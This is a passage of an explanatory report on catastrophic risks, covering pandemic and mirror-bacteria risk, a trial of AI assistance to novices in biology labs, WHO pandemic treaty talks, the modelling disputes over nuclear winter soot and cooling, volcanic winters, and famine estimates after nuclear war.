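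Even the upper figure does not imply a high risk of extinction. At 0.8 per cent a year, we would expect 0.8 such pandemics in a century, and about 1 in 24 would have to be an existential catastrophe to produce Ord's 1 in 30. At the lower rate, this source could not produce Ord's figure, because the figure would exceed the chance of such a pandemic happening. His estimate must therefore depend heavily on future weapons or other technologies whose risks we cannot estimate from past laboratory accidents.

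In their review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered the chance of extinction mainly from a bioweapon or engineered pathogen "extremely low" but did not rule it out. The review does not settle their disagreement with Ord, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins say that robust estimates are not possible.

In December 2024, a group of leading biologists warned about "mirror bacteria" and called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. Proteins and DNA could in principle exist in left-handed and right-handed versions. All known life uses the same version of each, and mirror bacteria would use the opposite versions. The group thought these bacteria would probably resist the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

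Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the 2024 group thought it was probably at least a decade away. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the risks and possible limits on research. That year in *Nature*, the chemist Ting Zhu, who studies mirror-image molecules, argued that an organism still far out of reach was not a reason to stop such work. The 2024 group had not asked for it to stop. It supported continued research on the molecules themselves, which may be useful in medicine. In practice, the two sides disagree about how close that research should come to a living mirror cell.

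### Can AI help novices in the laboratory?

AI could increase the risk if it enabled untrained people to do work that now requires an expert. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a harmless version of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of practical laboratory tasks using either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or the internet alone.

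The main outcome was completion of the core tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6 per cent of the others (about five) achieved. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was 69 per cent against 55 per cent. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have helped modestly or not at all.

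This is better evidence than a written test of biological knowledge, because participants had to do the physical work themselves. But it applies only to novices using models from mid-2025, so we cannot infer from it how much newer models would help or what an experienced biologist could do with them.

AI developers had already taken precautions. In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent two months later, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several such decisions. These decisions are compatible with the trial, since even a small or uncertain benefit to novices can justify safeguards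 when the possible harm is very large.

### The unfinished WHO Pandemic Agreement

Countries have agreed on a treaty to improve how they prevent and respond to pandemics, but it is not yet in force. WHO's governing assembly adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but left for later an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains that countries must finish this annex before they can sign and ratify the agreement.

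The annex would require countries to share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens quickly in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Developing countries could then supply the data for a vaccine with no guarantee of receiving any doses.

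Negotiators have also disagreed about which pathogens to include. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a draft that covers any pathogen that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency. This wording does not distinguish natural from engineered pathogens. A note in the draft leaves open whether to exclude influenza viruses for some purposes, even though influenza has caused more pandemics in the past century than any other disease.

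A ninth round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), countries repeated their aim of finishing the annex in time for the May 2027 assembly. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports significant progress on access and benefits, with three more sessions planned for January, February and March. Even if the assembly adopts the annex, the agreement will bind only the countries that ratify it.

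## How would a nuclear war cool the climate, and do the models agree?

A nuclear war would cool the climate if its fires lifted enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight for years. Climate models broadly agree that several million tonnes of soot at that height would cool the planet. Researchers mainly disagree about how much soot would get there. For a war between India and Pakistan, one group expects about 5 million tonnes and global cooling of more than 1 °C, while another expects only slight cooling.

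*Public health and nuclear winter* explains that "nuclear winter" in the strict sense means cooling so severe that winter temperatures occur in summer, while the loose sense also includes milder cooling, less rain and damage to the ozone layer. A large war might cause nuclear winter in the strict sense, but a small one could cause it only in the loose sense.

### From the explosion to the stratosphere

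The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion, which lasts about ten seconds for a one-megaton bomb, ignites flammable material kilometres away. The blast wave then starts more fires by breaking gas lines and damaging equipment, but it can also blow out flames or bury fuel under concrete. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by an expert committee, cites an estimate that rubble can reduce the initial fires by up to 30 to 40 per cent. The effect of rubble on the later stages of a fire is unclear.

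If enough of a city burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which a single column of hot air rises from the centre and air rushes in from all sides. The inward wind stops the fire from spreading outwards, and nearly everything within the burning area burns. In a conflagration, the wind instead drives a moving front of flame through the city. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s concluded that a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings on fire at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres.

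These conditions are inferred from very few fires. The fuel threshold is essentially the estimated fuel load of Hiroshima, 39 kilograms per square metre, so it does not show whether a city with somewhat less fuel would have burned differently. Hamburg had about four times as much fuel per square metre as Hiroshima. Nagasaki's fire covered only about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, perhaps because hills shielded buildings from the flash and there was less to burn. Experts also disagree about which fires of the Second World War were firestorms. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* includes Tokyo's, while the National Academies call it a conflagration.

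The smoke then has to rise above the rain. Most weather occurs in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where rain and snow remove most smoke within about a week. The stratosphere, the layer above, is too dry for rain and has little vertical mixing. The boundary between them is 7 or 8 kilometres up at the poles and at least 16 near the equator. The Hamburg firestorm of 1943 sent smoke to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, which could have reached the stratosphere over northern Europe on some days but would usually have been too low to reach it over India.

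Hotter and larger fires send smoke higher, while strong wind mixes cool air into the plume and holds it down. Water vapour condensing in the rising air releases heat that can lift the smoke several kilometres further, but the same water can form rain that washes soot out. The National Academies call this removal a major unknown.

Smoke that stops just below the stratosphere can still enter it, because soot (black carbon) absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which then rises. Satellites and ground instruments recorded this after the Australian wildfires of 2019 and 2020, when one body of smoke climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres in about two months. Only about 2.5 per cent of that smoke was soot. Some nuclear war simulations assume pure soot, which would rise faster and stay up longer.

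The Australian fires also give a rough idea of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. The National Academies estimate that the fires produced about 7.5 million tonnes of smoke particles and that about 28 per cent of these, plus or minus 27 percentage points, got that high. This estimate covers all the fires, including many too weak to lift smoke into the stratosphere, so the share from an intense city fire could be larger.

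Once the soot is in the stratosphere, the physics is more certain. In models, each million tonnes of soot, up to about 5 million, reduces the global average sunlight reaching the ground by about 2.7 watts per square metre. The usual average is about 185 watts per square metre, so 5 million tonnes would reduce it by roughly 7 per cent.

Doubling the amount of soot less than doubles the direct sunlight it blocks. Soot with an optical depth of τ lets through a fraction e<sup>−τ</sup> of direct sunlight, which is 37 per cent at an optical depth of 1, 14 per cent at 2 and 5 per cent at 3. A second layer of the same optical depth therefore blocks much less light than the first, because less remains to block. Land cools quickly under the darker sky, while the oceans cool slowly. Rainfall also declines because less water evaporates from a colder surface.

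### A soot budget

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is a product of five quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel burned × soot per kilogram burned × share lofted

If India and Pakistan exploded 100 bombs over each other's cities, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and each started a fire as large as Hiroshima's, about 1,200 square kilometres would burn. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues put the Hiroshima bomb at 15 kilotons in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, and its firestorm covered nearly 12 square kilometres. The table gives the resulting soot under three sets of assumptions, in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes.

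| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Area burned | 1,200 km² | 1,200 km² | 1,200 km² |
| Fuel per square metre | 15 kg | 40 kg | 160 kg |
| Fuel in the area | 18 Tg | 48 Tg | 192 Tg |
| Share burned | 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Soot per kilogram burned | 7.7 g | 7.7 g | 20 g |
| Soot produced | 0.07 Tg | 0.28 Tg | 3.8 Tg |
| Share lofted | 28 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
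| Soot in the stratosphere | 0.02 Tg | 0.14 Tg | 3.1 Tg |

The low fuel load is typical of American cities, the middle one matches Hiroshima and the high one matches Hamburg. Measurements of burning buildings give about 7.7 grams of soot per kilogram, while Owen Toon of the University of Colorado and his colleagues assumed 20 grams in their war scenarios. The low figure for lofting comes from Australia, and the high one assumes that rain removes a fifth of the soot on the way up. The middle figure is simply a value between the two.

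The high total is about 160 times the low one, although the bombs and the burned area are the same. Fuel accounts for a factor of nearly 11, and each of the other three uncertain quantities accounts for a factor of between 2 and 3. The four quantities are also likely to vary together, because a city with dense fuel burns more completely and sends its smoke higher. A result near either end of the range is therefore more likely than it would be if the quantities were independent.

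Even the high case falls short of the 5 Tg that many studies use. With its other assumptions unchanged, reaching 5 Tg would require about 260 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Toon and colleagues estimated fuel from population, using a baseline of 11 tonnes per person in the developed world. At that rate, the required fuel load implies about 24,000 people per square kilometre, which parts of Mumbai and Karachi exceed, but residents there may not each have 11 tonnes of combustible material around them. A study of Washington, DC, found 3 to 38 tonnes per person, depending on the district.

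Surveys of South Asian buildings found an average of 30 kilograms of fuel per square metre of floor space in homes in Kanpur, India, and 32 in offices in Islamabad, Pakistan. These figures are of limited help in estimating how much fuel a city holds per square metre of land, because buildings with several storeys would raise the average, while streets and open ground would lower it.

### From TTAPS to the modern models

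The first estimates were of smoke from forest fires. In 1982, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that a nuclear war burning a million square kilometres of forest would produce 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke. According to Superinteressante's *O que é inverno nuclear?*, they expected the smoke to block 50 to 99 per cent of the midday sunlight if it spread over the northern hemisphere.

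A year later, Richard Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan gave nuclear winter its name. Their paper, known as TTAPS after their initials, added burning cities. In its baseline war of 5,000 megatons, fires in city centres and suburbs covered about 240,000 square kilometres, and wildfires covered another 500,000. Together the fires released 225 Tg of smoke, including about 70 Tg of soot. Sunlight fell to a few per cent of normal, and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. As El Cronista's *Hay 72 minutos entre la explosión de 100 megatones y el comienzo* recounts, the team also found that 100 megatons exploded over large cities could have major effects on the climate.

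Past city fires did not contradict this. SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, pointed out that the fires of the Second World War were few and spread over many months, so little smoke accumulated. A major nuclear war could start thousands of fires at once.

But the TTAPS climate model was very simple. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air over land and left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research reported much milder cooling from a three-dimensional model that included both, and some people began to call this a "nuclear autumn". The TTAPS team accepted part of the correction. In 1990, it estimated that a full-scale war in summer would cool land in the northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20 °C, which would still be enough to ruin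 a harvest.

The theory lost more credibility in 1991, when Iraqi troops set fire to over 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that such smoke might disrupt farming in South Asia, but the smoke mostly stayed low in the atmosphere and soon washed out. The wells burned as separate fires spread over a wide area, so they were a poor test of a firestorm, but they did show that very black smoke does not necessarily rise to the stratosphere.

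Interest revived after 2006, when Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Toon and their colleagues returned to the problem with newer models. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) describes their work as the first to use a combined model of the atmosphere and oceans for nuclear winter, and the first to simulate a full decade. Earlier models typically covered weeks or months and could not follow the soot high into the stratosphere. In the new models, sunlight lifted the soot to that height and kept it there for years, so the cooling lasted much longer than anyone had calculated in the 1980s.

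Robock's team found that 5 Tg of soot from an India–Pakistan war would cool the planet by about 1.25 °C. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 Tg would cool it by 7 to 8 °C, more than the difference between the last ice age and the pre-industrial climate. Thirty times as much soot produced only about six times as much cooling, partly because once most of the sunlight is blocked, additional soot has less left to block.

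### A war between the United States and Russia

Joshua Coupe and colleagues (2019) tested the 150 Tg result with a newer model, WACCM4. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, calls their paper a replay of TTAPS with current arsenals and modern climate models. The 2007 model divided the atmosphere into 23 layers up to 80 kilometres and assumed soot particles of a fixed size. WACCM4 has 66 layers up to 140 kilometres and a finer horizontal grid. It also simulates ozone chemistry and lets soot particles stick together and grow.

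Larger particles fall faster, and the soot left the atmosphere sooner in WACCM4 than in the older model, but the cooling in the first few years was greater. In both models, summer temperatures fell below freezing over much of the northern hemisphere, which is a nuclear winter even in the strict sense.

This agreement is good evidence about the effects of 150 Tg of soot, though Robock took part in both studies. Simulations of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs are a more independent comparison. In *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, 200 Tg of soot cooled the planet by only 2 to 3 °C, and 500 Tg by 4 to 6 °C. The conditions are too different to test the nuclear result directly, but such a large gap suggests that the predicted cooling depends heavily on the choice of model and the treatment of the soot.

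Both climate models start with 150 Tg of soot in the atmosphere and don't test whether a war would put that much there. If each kilogram of fuel produces 20 grams of soot, at least 7,500 Tg of fuel would have to burn. The city fires in the TTAPS baseline burned 4,950 Tg, and all the TTAPS fires together produced less than half of the 150 Tg of soot, although the world had several times as many warheads in 1983 as it has now. Robock and Toon's group reaches 150 Tg largely by assuming that warheads would hit the most densely populated areas, where there is most to burn.

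Military planners might choose other targets, such as missile silos in open country. The National Academies note that some studies assumed a country would use its whole arsenal, but that earlier Academies reports and military strategy suggest about half is more likely. Less soot could still be disastrous. In another simulation by Robock's team, 50 Tg of soot, a third of the full amount, cooled the planet by about 3.5 °C.

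### The India–Pakistan dispute

Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, studied the same war as Robock's team, with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each. Robock's team had started its climate model with 5 Tg of soot already in the upper atmosphere. Reisner's group also simulated the earlier steps, using one model for the fireball, another for the spread of the fire and the rise of its smoke, and a third for the climate.

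When they started their climate model with 5 Tg of soot about 9 to 13 kilometres up, they found cooling similar to Robock's. But their own fire model produced 3.7 Tg of soot, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain removed it. Temperatures then changed only slightly, with no significant effect after five years. They concluded that a nuclear winter from such a war was very unlikely.

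Robock, Toon and colleagues replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was not a firestorm. Reisner's group had modelled a suburban part of Atlanta with widely spaced buildings rather than the crowded centre of an Indian or Pakistani city. The fire model also left out the heat released by condensing water, which can raise a plume by several kilometres. Reisner's group answered that denser fuel would not change its conclusion, because a fire short of oxygen cannot burn all its fuel quickly.

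Reisner's group and Toon's group reached similar soot totals, 3.7 and 5 Tg, from very different amounts of burned fuel. The National Academies explain that Reisner's group assumed all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, equivalent to 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. The group chose this extreme value as a worst case. Toon's group assumed 20 grams. These values imply that only about 4 Tg of fuel burned in Reisner's study, compared with about 250 Tg in Toon's.

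Hiroshima's firestorm had about 450,000 tonnes of fuel to burn, at 39 kilograms per square metre over nearly 12 square kilometres. Reisner's average fire burned about 37,000 tonnes, a twelfth of that, while Toon's burned 2.5 million tonnes, more than five times Hiroshima's total. Modern cities can hold far more fuel than wartime Hiroshima did, but many of their buildings are concrete, while Hiroshima's were mostly wood.

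| | Reisner's group | Robock and Toon's group |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned per bomb | About 37,000 tonnes | About 2.5 million tonnes |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel | 1,000 g, as an upper limit | 20 g |
| Type of fire | Simulated, no firestorm | Usually assumed to be a firestorm |
| Starting height of the soot | Calculated, mostly below 12 km | Assumed, in the upper troposphere |
| Cooling | Slight | About 1.25 °C |

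Each side therefore has a weakness. If Reisner's fires had produced soot at the rate measured in burning buildings, the total would have been only about 0.03 Tg, too little to distinguish its effect from ordinary changes in the weather. But that total is low partly because the simulated fires burned so little fuel. Robock and Toon's group used more plausible amounts of fuel for crowded cities, but assumed that firestorms would occur without showing it. The National Academies consider it unlikely that every explosion would cause one.

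Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found that both outcomes are possible. In their simulations, weak fires lifted smoke only 2 to 4 kilometres and had a negligible effect on the climate. More intense fires put a larger share of their smoke into the upper troposphere, where sunlight could lift it further, and caused more cooling. The fuel in the target cities is therefore the most important thing to measure.

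Wagman's model also removed soot faster. The amount in the stratosphere fell to 37 per cent of its starting value in two to three years, compared with about eight years in WACCM4. Of an initial 5 Tg, 0.7 Tg would remain after five years if this decline took 2.5 years, and 2.7 Tg if it took eight. Even if researchers agreed about the fires, they would still disagree about whether the cooling would last a few years or more than a decade.

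### The National Academies and the United Nations

The US Congress asked the National Academies to review this evidence, and their committee reported in June 2025. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the cooling from any particular war, so it did not determine which side is right about India and Pakistan. It described four wars that modellers could use as common starting points, three with 2,000, 400 and 150 nuclear explosions and one with a single explosion. At a public event, the National Academies encouraged researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

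The committee accepted that enough soot in the stratosphere would darken and cool the surface, and that the effects on the oceans and ice could outlast the soot by decades. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people and economies would respond. Few people have measured the fuel in modern cities or the smoke from burning ones. Most studies also leave out organic carbon, which usually outweighs soot in wildfire smoke and affects how high the smoke rises.

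The main recommendation of the National Academies study was a coordinated comparison, with several groups running different models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains U.S. nuclear weapons and oversees Los Alamos and Livermore, paid for the study. The National Academies state that the study's conclusions do not necessarily reflect the agency's views. Scientists remain divided, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), an article for the Arms Control Association, is about that division.

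A second review is under way at the United Nations, where the General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create an independent panel on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, from local damage to the global climate. The last United Nations study of this breadth appeared in 1988. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel's 21 experts must report in 2027. The panel first met in September 2025, held a public consultation in April 2026 and had another session scheduled in Geneva for 14 to 18 September.

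One of its deputy chairs, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki. The Nation's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) quotes him as hoping to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". The models do not show this, because they predict only the weather, even with 150 Tg of soot. Whether anyone would survive depends on food and how people share it.

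Newer simulations are more detailed but mostly assume the same amounts of soot as earlier ones. Ranjithkumar and colleagues at the University of Exeter modelled 5 Tg of soot from a war on the Ukraine–Russia border. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, reports that the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1 °C on average in the first year, with falls of up to 5 °C in parts of Russia and 4 °C in parts of the United States. The main belt of tropical rain would move south by 2 to 6 degrees of latitude.

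Rainfall in the northern mid-latitudes fell by 20 to 40 per cent, and by up to 80 per cent in parts of Asia and West Africa, according to UNIAN's *Ядерная война на границе Украины с РФ*. Two-thirds of the soot fell out within four years, and the climate largely recovered in about six. This timing is closer to Wagman's short-lived soot than to the eight years in WACCM4.

Soot would also damage the ozone layer by heating the stratosphere and speeding up the reactions that destroy ozone. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses earlier simulations of 5 and 150 Tg of soot, including one that Yook and colleagues updated in 2025. It estimates that the extra ultraviolet light after even an India–Pakistan war would cause thousands of deaths. Like the Exeter study, it assumes that such a war would produce 5 Tg of soot, so neither study tests whether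 it would.

### Volcanic winters

Large volcanic eruptions also cool the climate by reducing sunlight, and people have experienced many of them, but the particles are different. A volcano injects sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, known as sulphate. The eruption itself lifts the gas, so a volcanic winter, unlike a nuclear one, does not depend on what a city contains or how it burns.

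The best-documented example followed the April 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which released about 60 Tg of sulphur dioxide. The world cooled by only about 0.5 °C on average, but the following year became known as the "year without a summer". Snow fell in New England in June, and parts of western and central Europe were 2 to 3 °C colder than usual that summer. Harvests failed, grain prices rose sharply and people rioted over food. As in the Exeter simulation, changes in some farming regions were much larger than the global average.

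Toba, on the Indonesian island of Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago and produced roughly 2,800 cubic kilometres of magma, many times as much as Tambora. In the 1990s, some researchers proposed that it caused a volcanic winter so severe that only a few thousand people survived. They pointed to genetic evidence that the ancestors of living people once numbered only a few thousand breeding adults. Some early simulations, which assumed enormous sulphur releases, showed global cooling of 10 °C or more.

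Most of the later evidence points to a milder effect on people. At Pinnacle Point, on the South African coast, archaeologists found microscopic glass from Toba within a long record of human occupation. People kept living there and left more remains after the eruption than before it. Stone tools in southern India are similar above and below the ash, and mud from Lake Malawi in East Africa shows no clear sign of a severe cold period. The genetic pattern could instead have arisen because small groups leaving Africa carried only part of its genetic diversity.

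These sites make it hard to argue that Toba nearly ended the species, but they do not rule out heavy losses elsewhere. The coast of South Africa had shellfish when other food was scarce, and a few very cold years could leave little trace in lake mud.

Climate modellers have also lowered some of their estimates of volcanic cooling. When an eruption releases a very large amount of sulphur, the resulting droplets collide more often and grow. Larger droplets fall out sooner, reflect less sunlight per tonne and trap more of the Earth's heat. Nobody knows exactly how large Toba's droplets became, and plausible sizes give anything from slight to severe cooling. A NASA-led study in 2024 concluded that even the largest eruptions probably cooled the planet by no more than 1.5 °C.

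Soot is more dangerous than sulphate, tonne for tonne. Sulphate mainly reflects sunlight, while soot absorbs it, heats the air around it and rises. Most volcanic sulphate leaves the stratosphere within two or three years, but soot that has risen higher takes longer to come down. In Robock's simulation, 5 Tg of soot cooled the world more than twice as much as Tambora's 60 Tg of sulphur dioxide. Tambora is therefore a useful guide to how harvests respond to sudden cooling, but not to how long soot would stay in the stratosphere.

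The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago produced far more soot and sulphur particles than any nuclear war would, and researchers still disagree about which caused more of the cooling. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* cites one model in which soot caused most of the initial cold and another in which sulphur did. The paper also lowers the estimate of the sulphur released from 325 billion tonnes to about 67 billion, which would make the first years after the impact less severe.

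## How many would starve in a nuclear winter, and how likely is the war?

A nuclear winter would kill mainly through hunger, and most of the victims would live in countries that nobody had bombed. The best-known estimate, by Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues (2022), is that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Both figures depend on the amount of soot, which scientists dispute, and on how people would use the remaining food. The chance of such a war is even harder to estimate.

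### From soot to deaths

Xia's team, which included Robock and Toon, used a climate model to calculate the weather that would follow six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, from 5 to 150 million tonnes (Tg). In the simulations, average temperatures over farmland fell by up to 1.5 °C with 5 Tg and by up to 14.8 °C with 150 Tg. The team then used a crop model to calculate the harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and a fishery model to calculate the catch at sea. They assumed that harvests of all other crops would fall by the average for these four, and that meat and milk production would fall with the supply of grass and feed.

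With 5 Tg of soot, the four crops provided 7 per cent fewer calories on average over the first five years, a larger shortfall than any since global records began in 1961. With 150 Tg, the loss reached about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years. Fish could not make up for this loss, because wild fish from the sea supply only about 0.5 per cent of the world's calories.

To get from calories to deaths, the team assumed that countries would stop trading food and would use up their stores in the first year. In the second year, each country would have only what it produced. The calculation gives 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough for an underweight person to keep working, to as many people as possible. Everyone else gets nothing and dies by the end of that year. If a country has N people and produces an average of C kilocalories per person per day, and C is below 1,911, then:

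deaths = N × (1 − C ÷ 1,911)

A country of 100 million people with 1,274 kilocalories each a day could feed two-thirds of them, and about 33 million would die. This calculation assumes that food is shared to keep as many people alive as possible, and isn't a forecast of what governments would do. Equal shares might leave everyone starving, so the estimate is close to the lowest death toll that the food allows.

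The table gives the results for 6.7 billion people, the 2010 population of the countries in the study, if they eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock.

| Soot | Bombs on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of population |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4 per cent |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14 per cent |
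| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21 per cent |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31 per cent |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37 per cent |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80 per cent |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and only the two largest produce the usually quoted 2 billion deaths. Reisner's and Robock's groups argued about the war in the first row. By most estimates, India and Pakistan have fewer than 400 warheads between them, so they could not yet fight the 500-bomb war.

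The American-Russian war scenario is also close to a worst case. It assumes 4,400 warheads hit cities, while SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states together had 4,012 warheads deployed on missiles and aircraft in January 2026. The two countries have thousands more in storage, but they would need time to load them, and some warheads would be used on military targets.

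### What changes the toll?

For the smaller wars, the assumption about trade matters most. Xia's team calculated that if food trade stopped without any war, the world could feed only 94.8 per cent of its people, leaving about 350 million without food. That is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg case, where people make up part of the loss by eating animal feed. If countries shared food evenly, everyone could eat normally after the 5 Tg war, even with no change to livestock or waste.

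Even the 47 Tg war would leave enough food for everyone if countries shared it evenly, people ate all the grain now fed to animals, and households wasted nothing. The same soot and harvests could therefore lead to anywhere from zero to 2.5 billion deaths from hunger. Perfect sharing is very unlikely, though. In 2020, more than 700 million people were undernourished even though the world grew more than enough food for everyone.

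These choices make less difference after the largest war. If households stopped wasting food, the death toll would fall from 5.34 billion to 5.08 billion. Diverting half of the animal feed would hardly help, because there would be little feed left to divert. Food supplies would fall by 99 per cent in the United States, Russia and China, but by 65 per cent in India, which is warmer. Australia would do much better, because wheat would provide almost half of its calories if trade stopped, and its simulated wheat harvest fell only slightly or grew in the cooler weather.

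The study leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light and the destruction of ports and roads, all of which could raise the toll. It may also overstate the toll, because it leaves out farmers' switching to hardier crops and counts people killed by the bombs among those who need food. The team ran its climate model only once for each case above 5 Tg and used a single crop model throughout.

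### Could people grow other food?

Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, looked for ways to feed people through a 150 Tg winter. They took the harvest losses from Xia's team and added measures to a month-by-month model of food supplies over ten years. They then estimated the share of people who could receive 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month.

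Rivers and colleagues found that, with no trade and no adaptation, there would be enough food for 15 per cent of people. The next table adds measures cumulatively. "Simple measures" means that people waste less food and eat most of the crops now used for biofuel and animal feed. "Resilient foods" need little warmth or sunlight, such as seaweed, hardy crops moved to the tropics, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Low-cost greenhouses would protect other crops.

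| Measures | No food trade | Trade continues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple measures | 29 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Also rationing stored food and feeding people before animals | 51 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Also resilient foods | 68 per cent | 109 per cent |

With rationing in place, continued trade and resilient foods help by almost the same amount, but either one alone would leave nearly a third of humanity without food. In the model, there is enough for everyone only when both are available. Rivers and colleagues treat the shares of people fed as upper limits on survival, since the model leaves out fighting, economic collapse and the direct effects of the bombs. Most of the team works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, an organisation that promotes such preparations.

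Seaweed could supply up to 10 per cent of people's calories, but builders would have to add 2,100 square kilometres of farms a day. That would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times the output in 2016. As a sign of how fast the industry can expand, the study cites seaweed farms in one part of the South China Sea, which grew from almost nothing to 15 square kilometres between 2000 and 2011. The greenhouses would cover 190 million hectares, nearly the area of Mexico. Rivers and colleagues think research and trial plants costing $30 million to $300 million beforehand would make a reasonably successful expansion possible.

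There is some historical support for the simpler measures. After Tambora, New England farmers sold animals they could not feed, and people ate fish they had disliked. During the Second World War, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands moved from livestock and cash crops to staples, and rationing improved the diet of Britain's poorest people, but those countries had normal sunlight. Nobody has tested any of these foods in a nuclear winter, and as *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* acknowledges, researchers have no direct evidence of how severe one would be.

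Past crises suggest that countries would restrict food exports in a nuclear winter. Several banned them during the rice price rises of 2007 and 2008, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, all tiny shocks compared with the loss of most of a harvest. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* uses a network model of the grain and soybean trade, in which a severe loss of sunlight cuts imports by 50 to 100 per cent in many countries.

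A few island countries might be able to feed themselves without trade. Poladova (2026), in *Fragile nuclear order faces its toughest test in decades*, reports a study that found Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu to be the island countries best able to do so after a sudden loss of sunlight. The sea around them cools more slowly than land, and some export far more food than they eat.

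Growing enough food is only part of the problem. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* models New Zealand with no imports or exports. A real loss of trade would also cut off the diesel that New Zealand imports for its tractors and lorries. Xia's team expected many refugees to reach Australia and New Zealand, which would increase the demand for food but also add workers.

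### Would it end civilisation or the species?

Even under the 150 Tg estimate, roughly a billion people would survive, about as many as lived in 1800. Many would be in the southern hemisphere, far from the fighting. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

Scientists still disagree about the soot, which was one of the reasons Bostrom gave in 2002 for not ruling out extinction. But newer famine models make extinction look less likely than it did then, because even in their worst case many people would still have food.

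His concern about future arms races is harder to dismiss. He noted that the world had about 2,000 tons of plutonium, roughly ten times the amount in its warheads. A study of today's weapons cannot rule out much larger arsenals in future. He also thought that survivors of a collapse might die out later.

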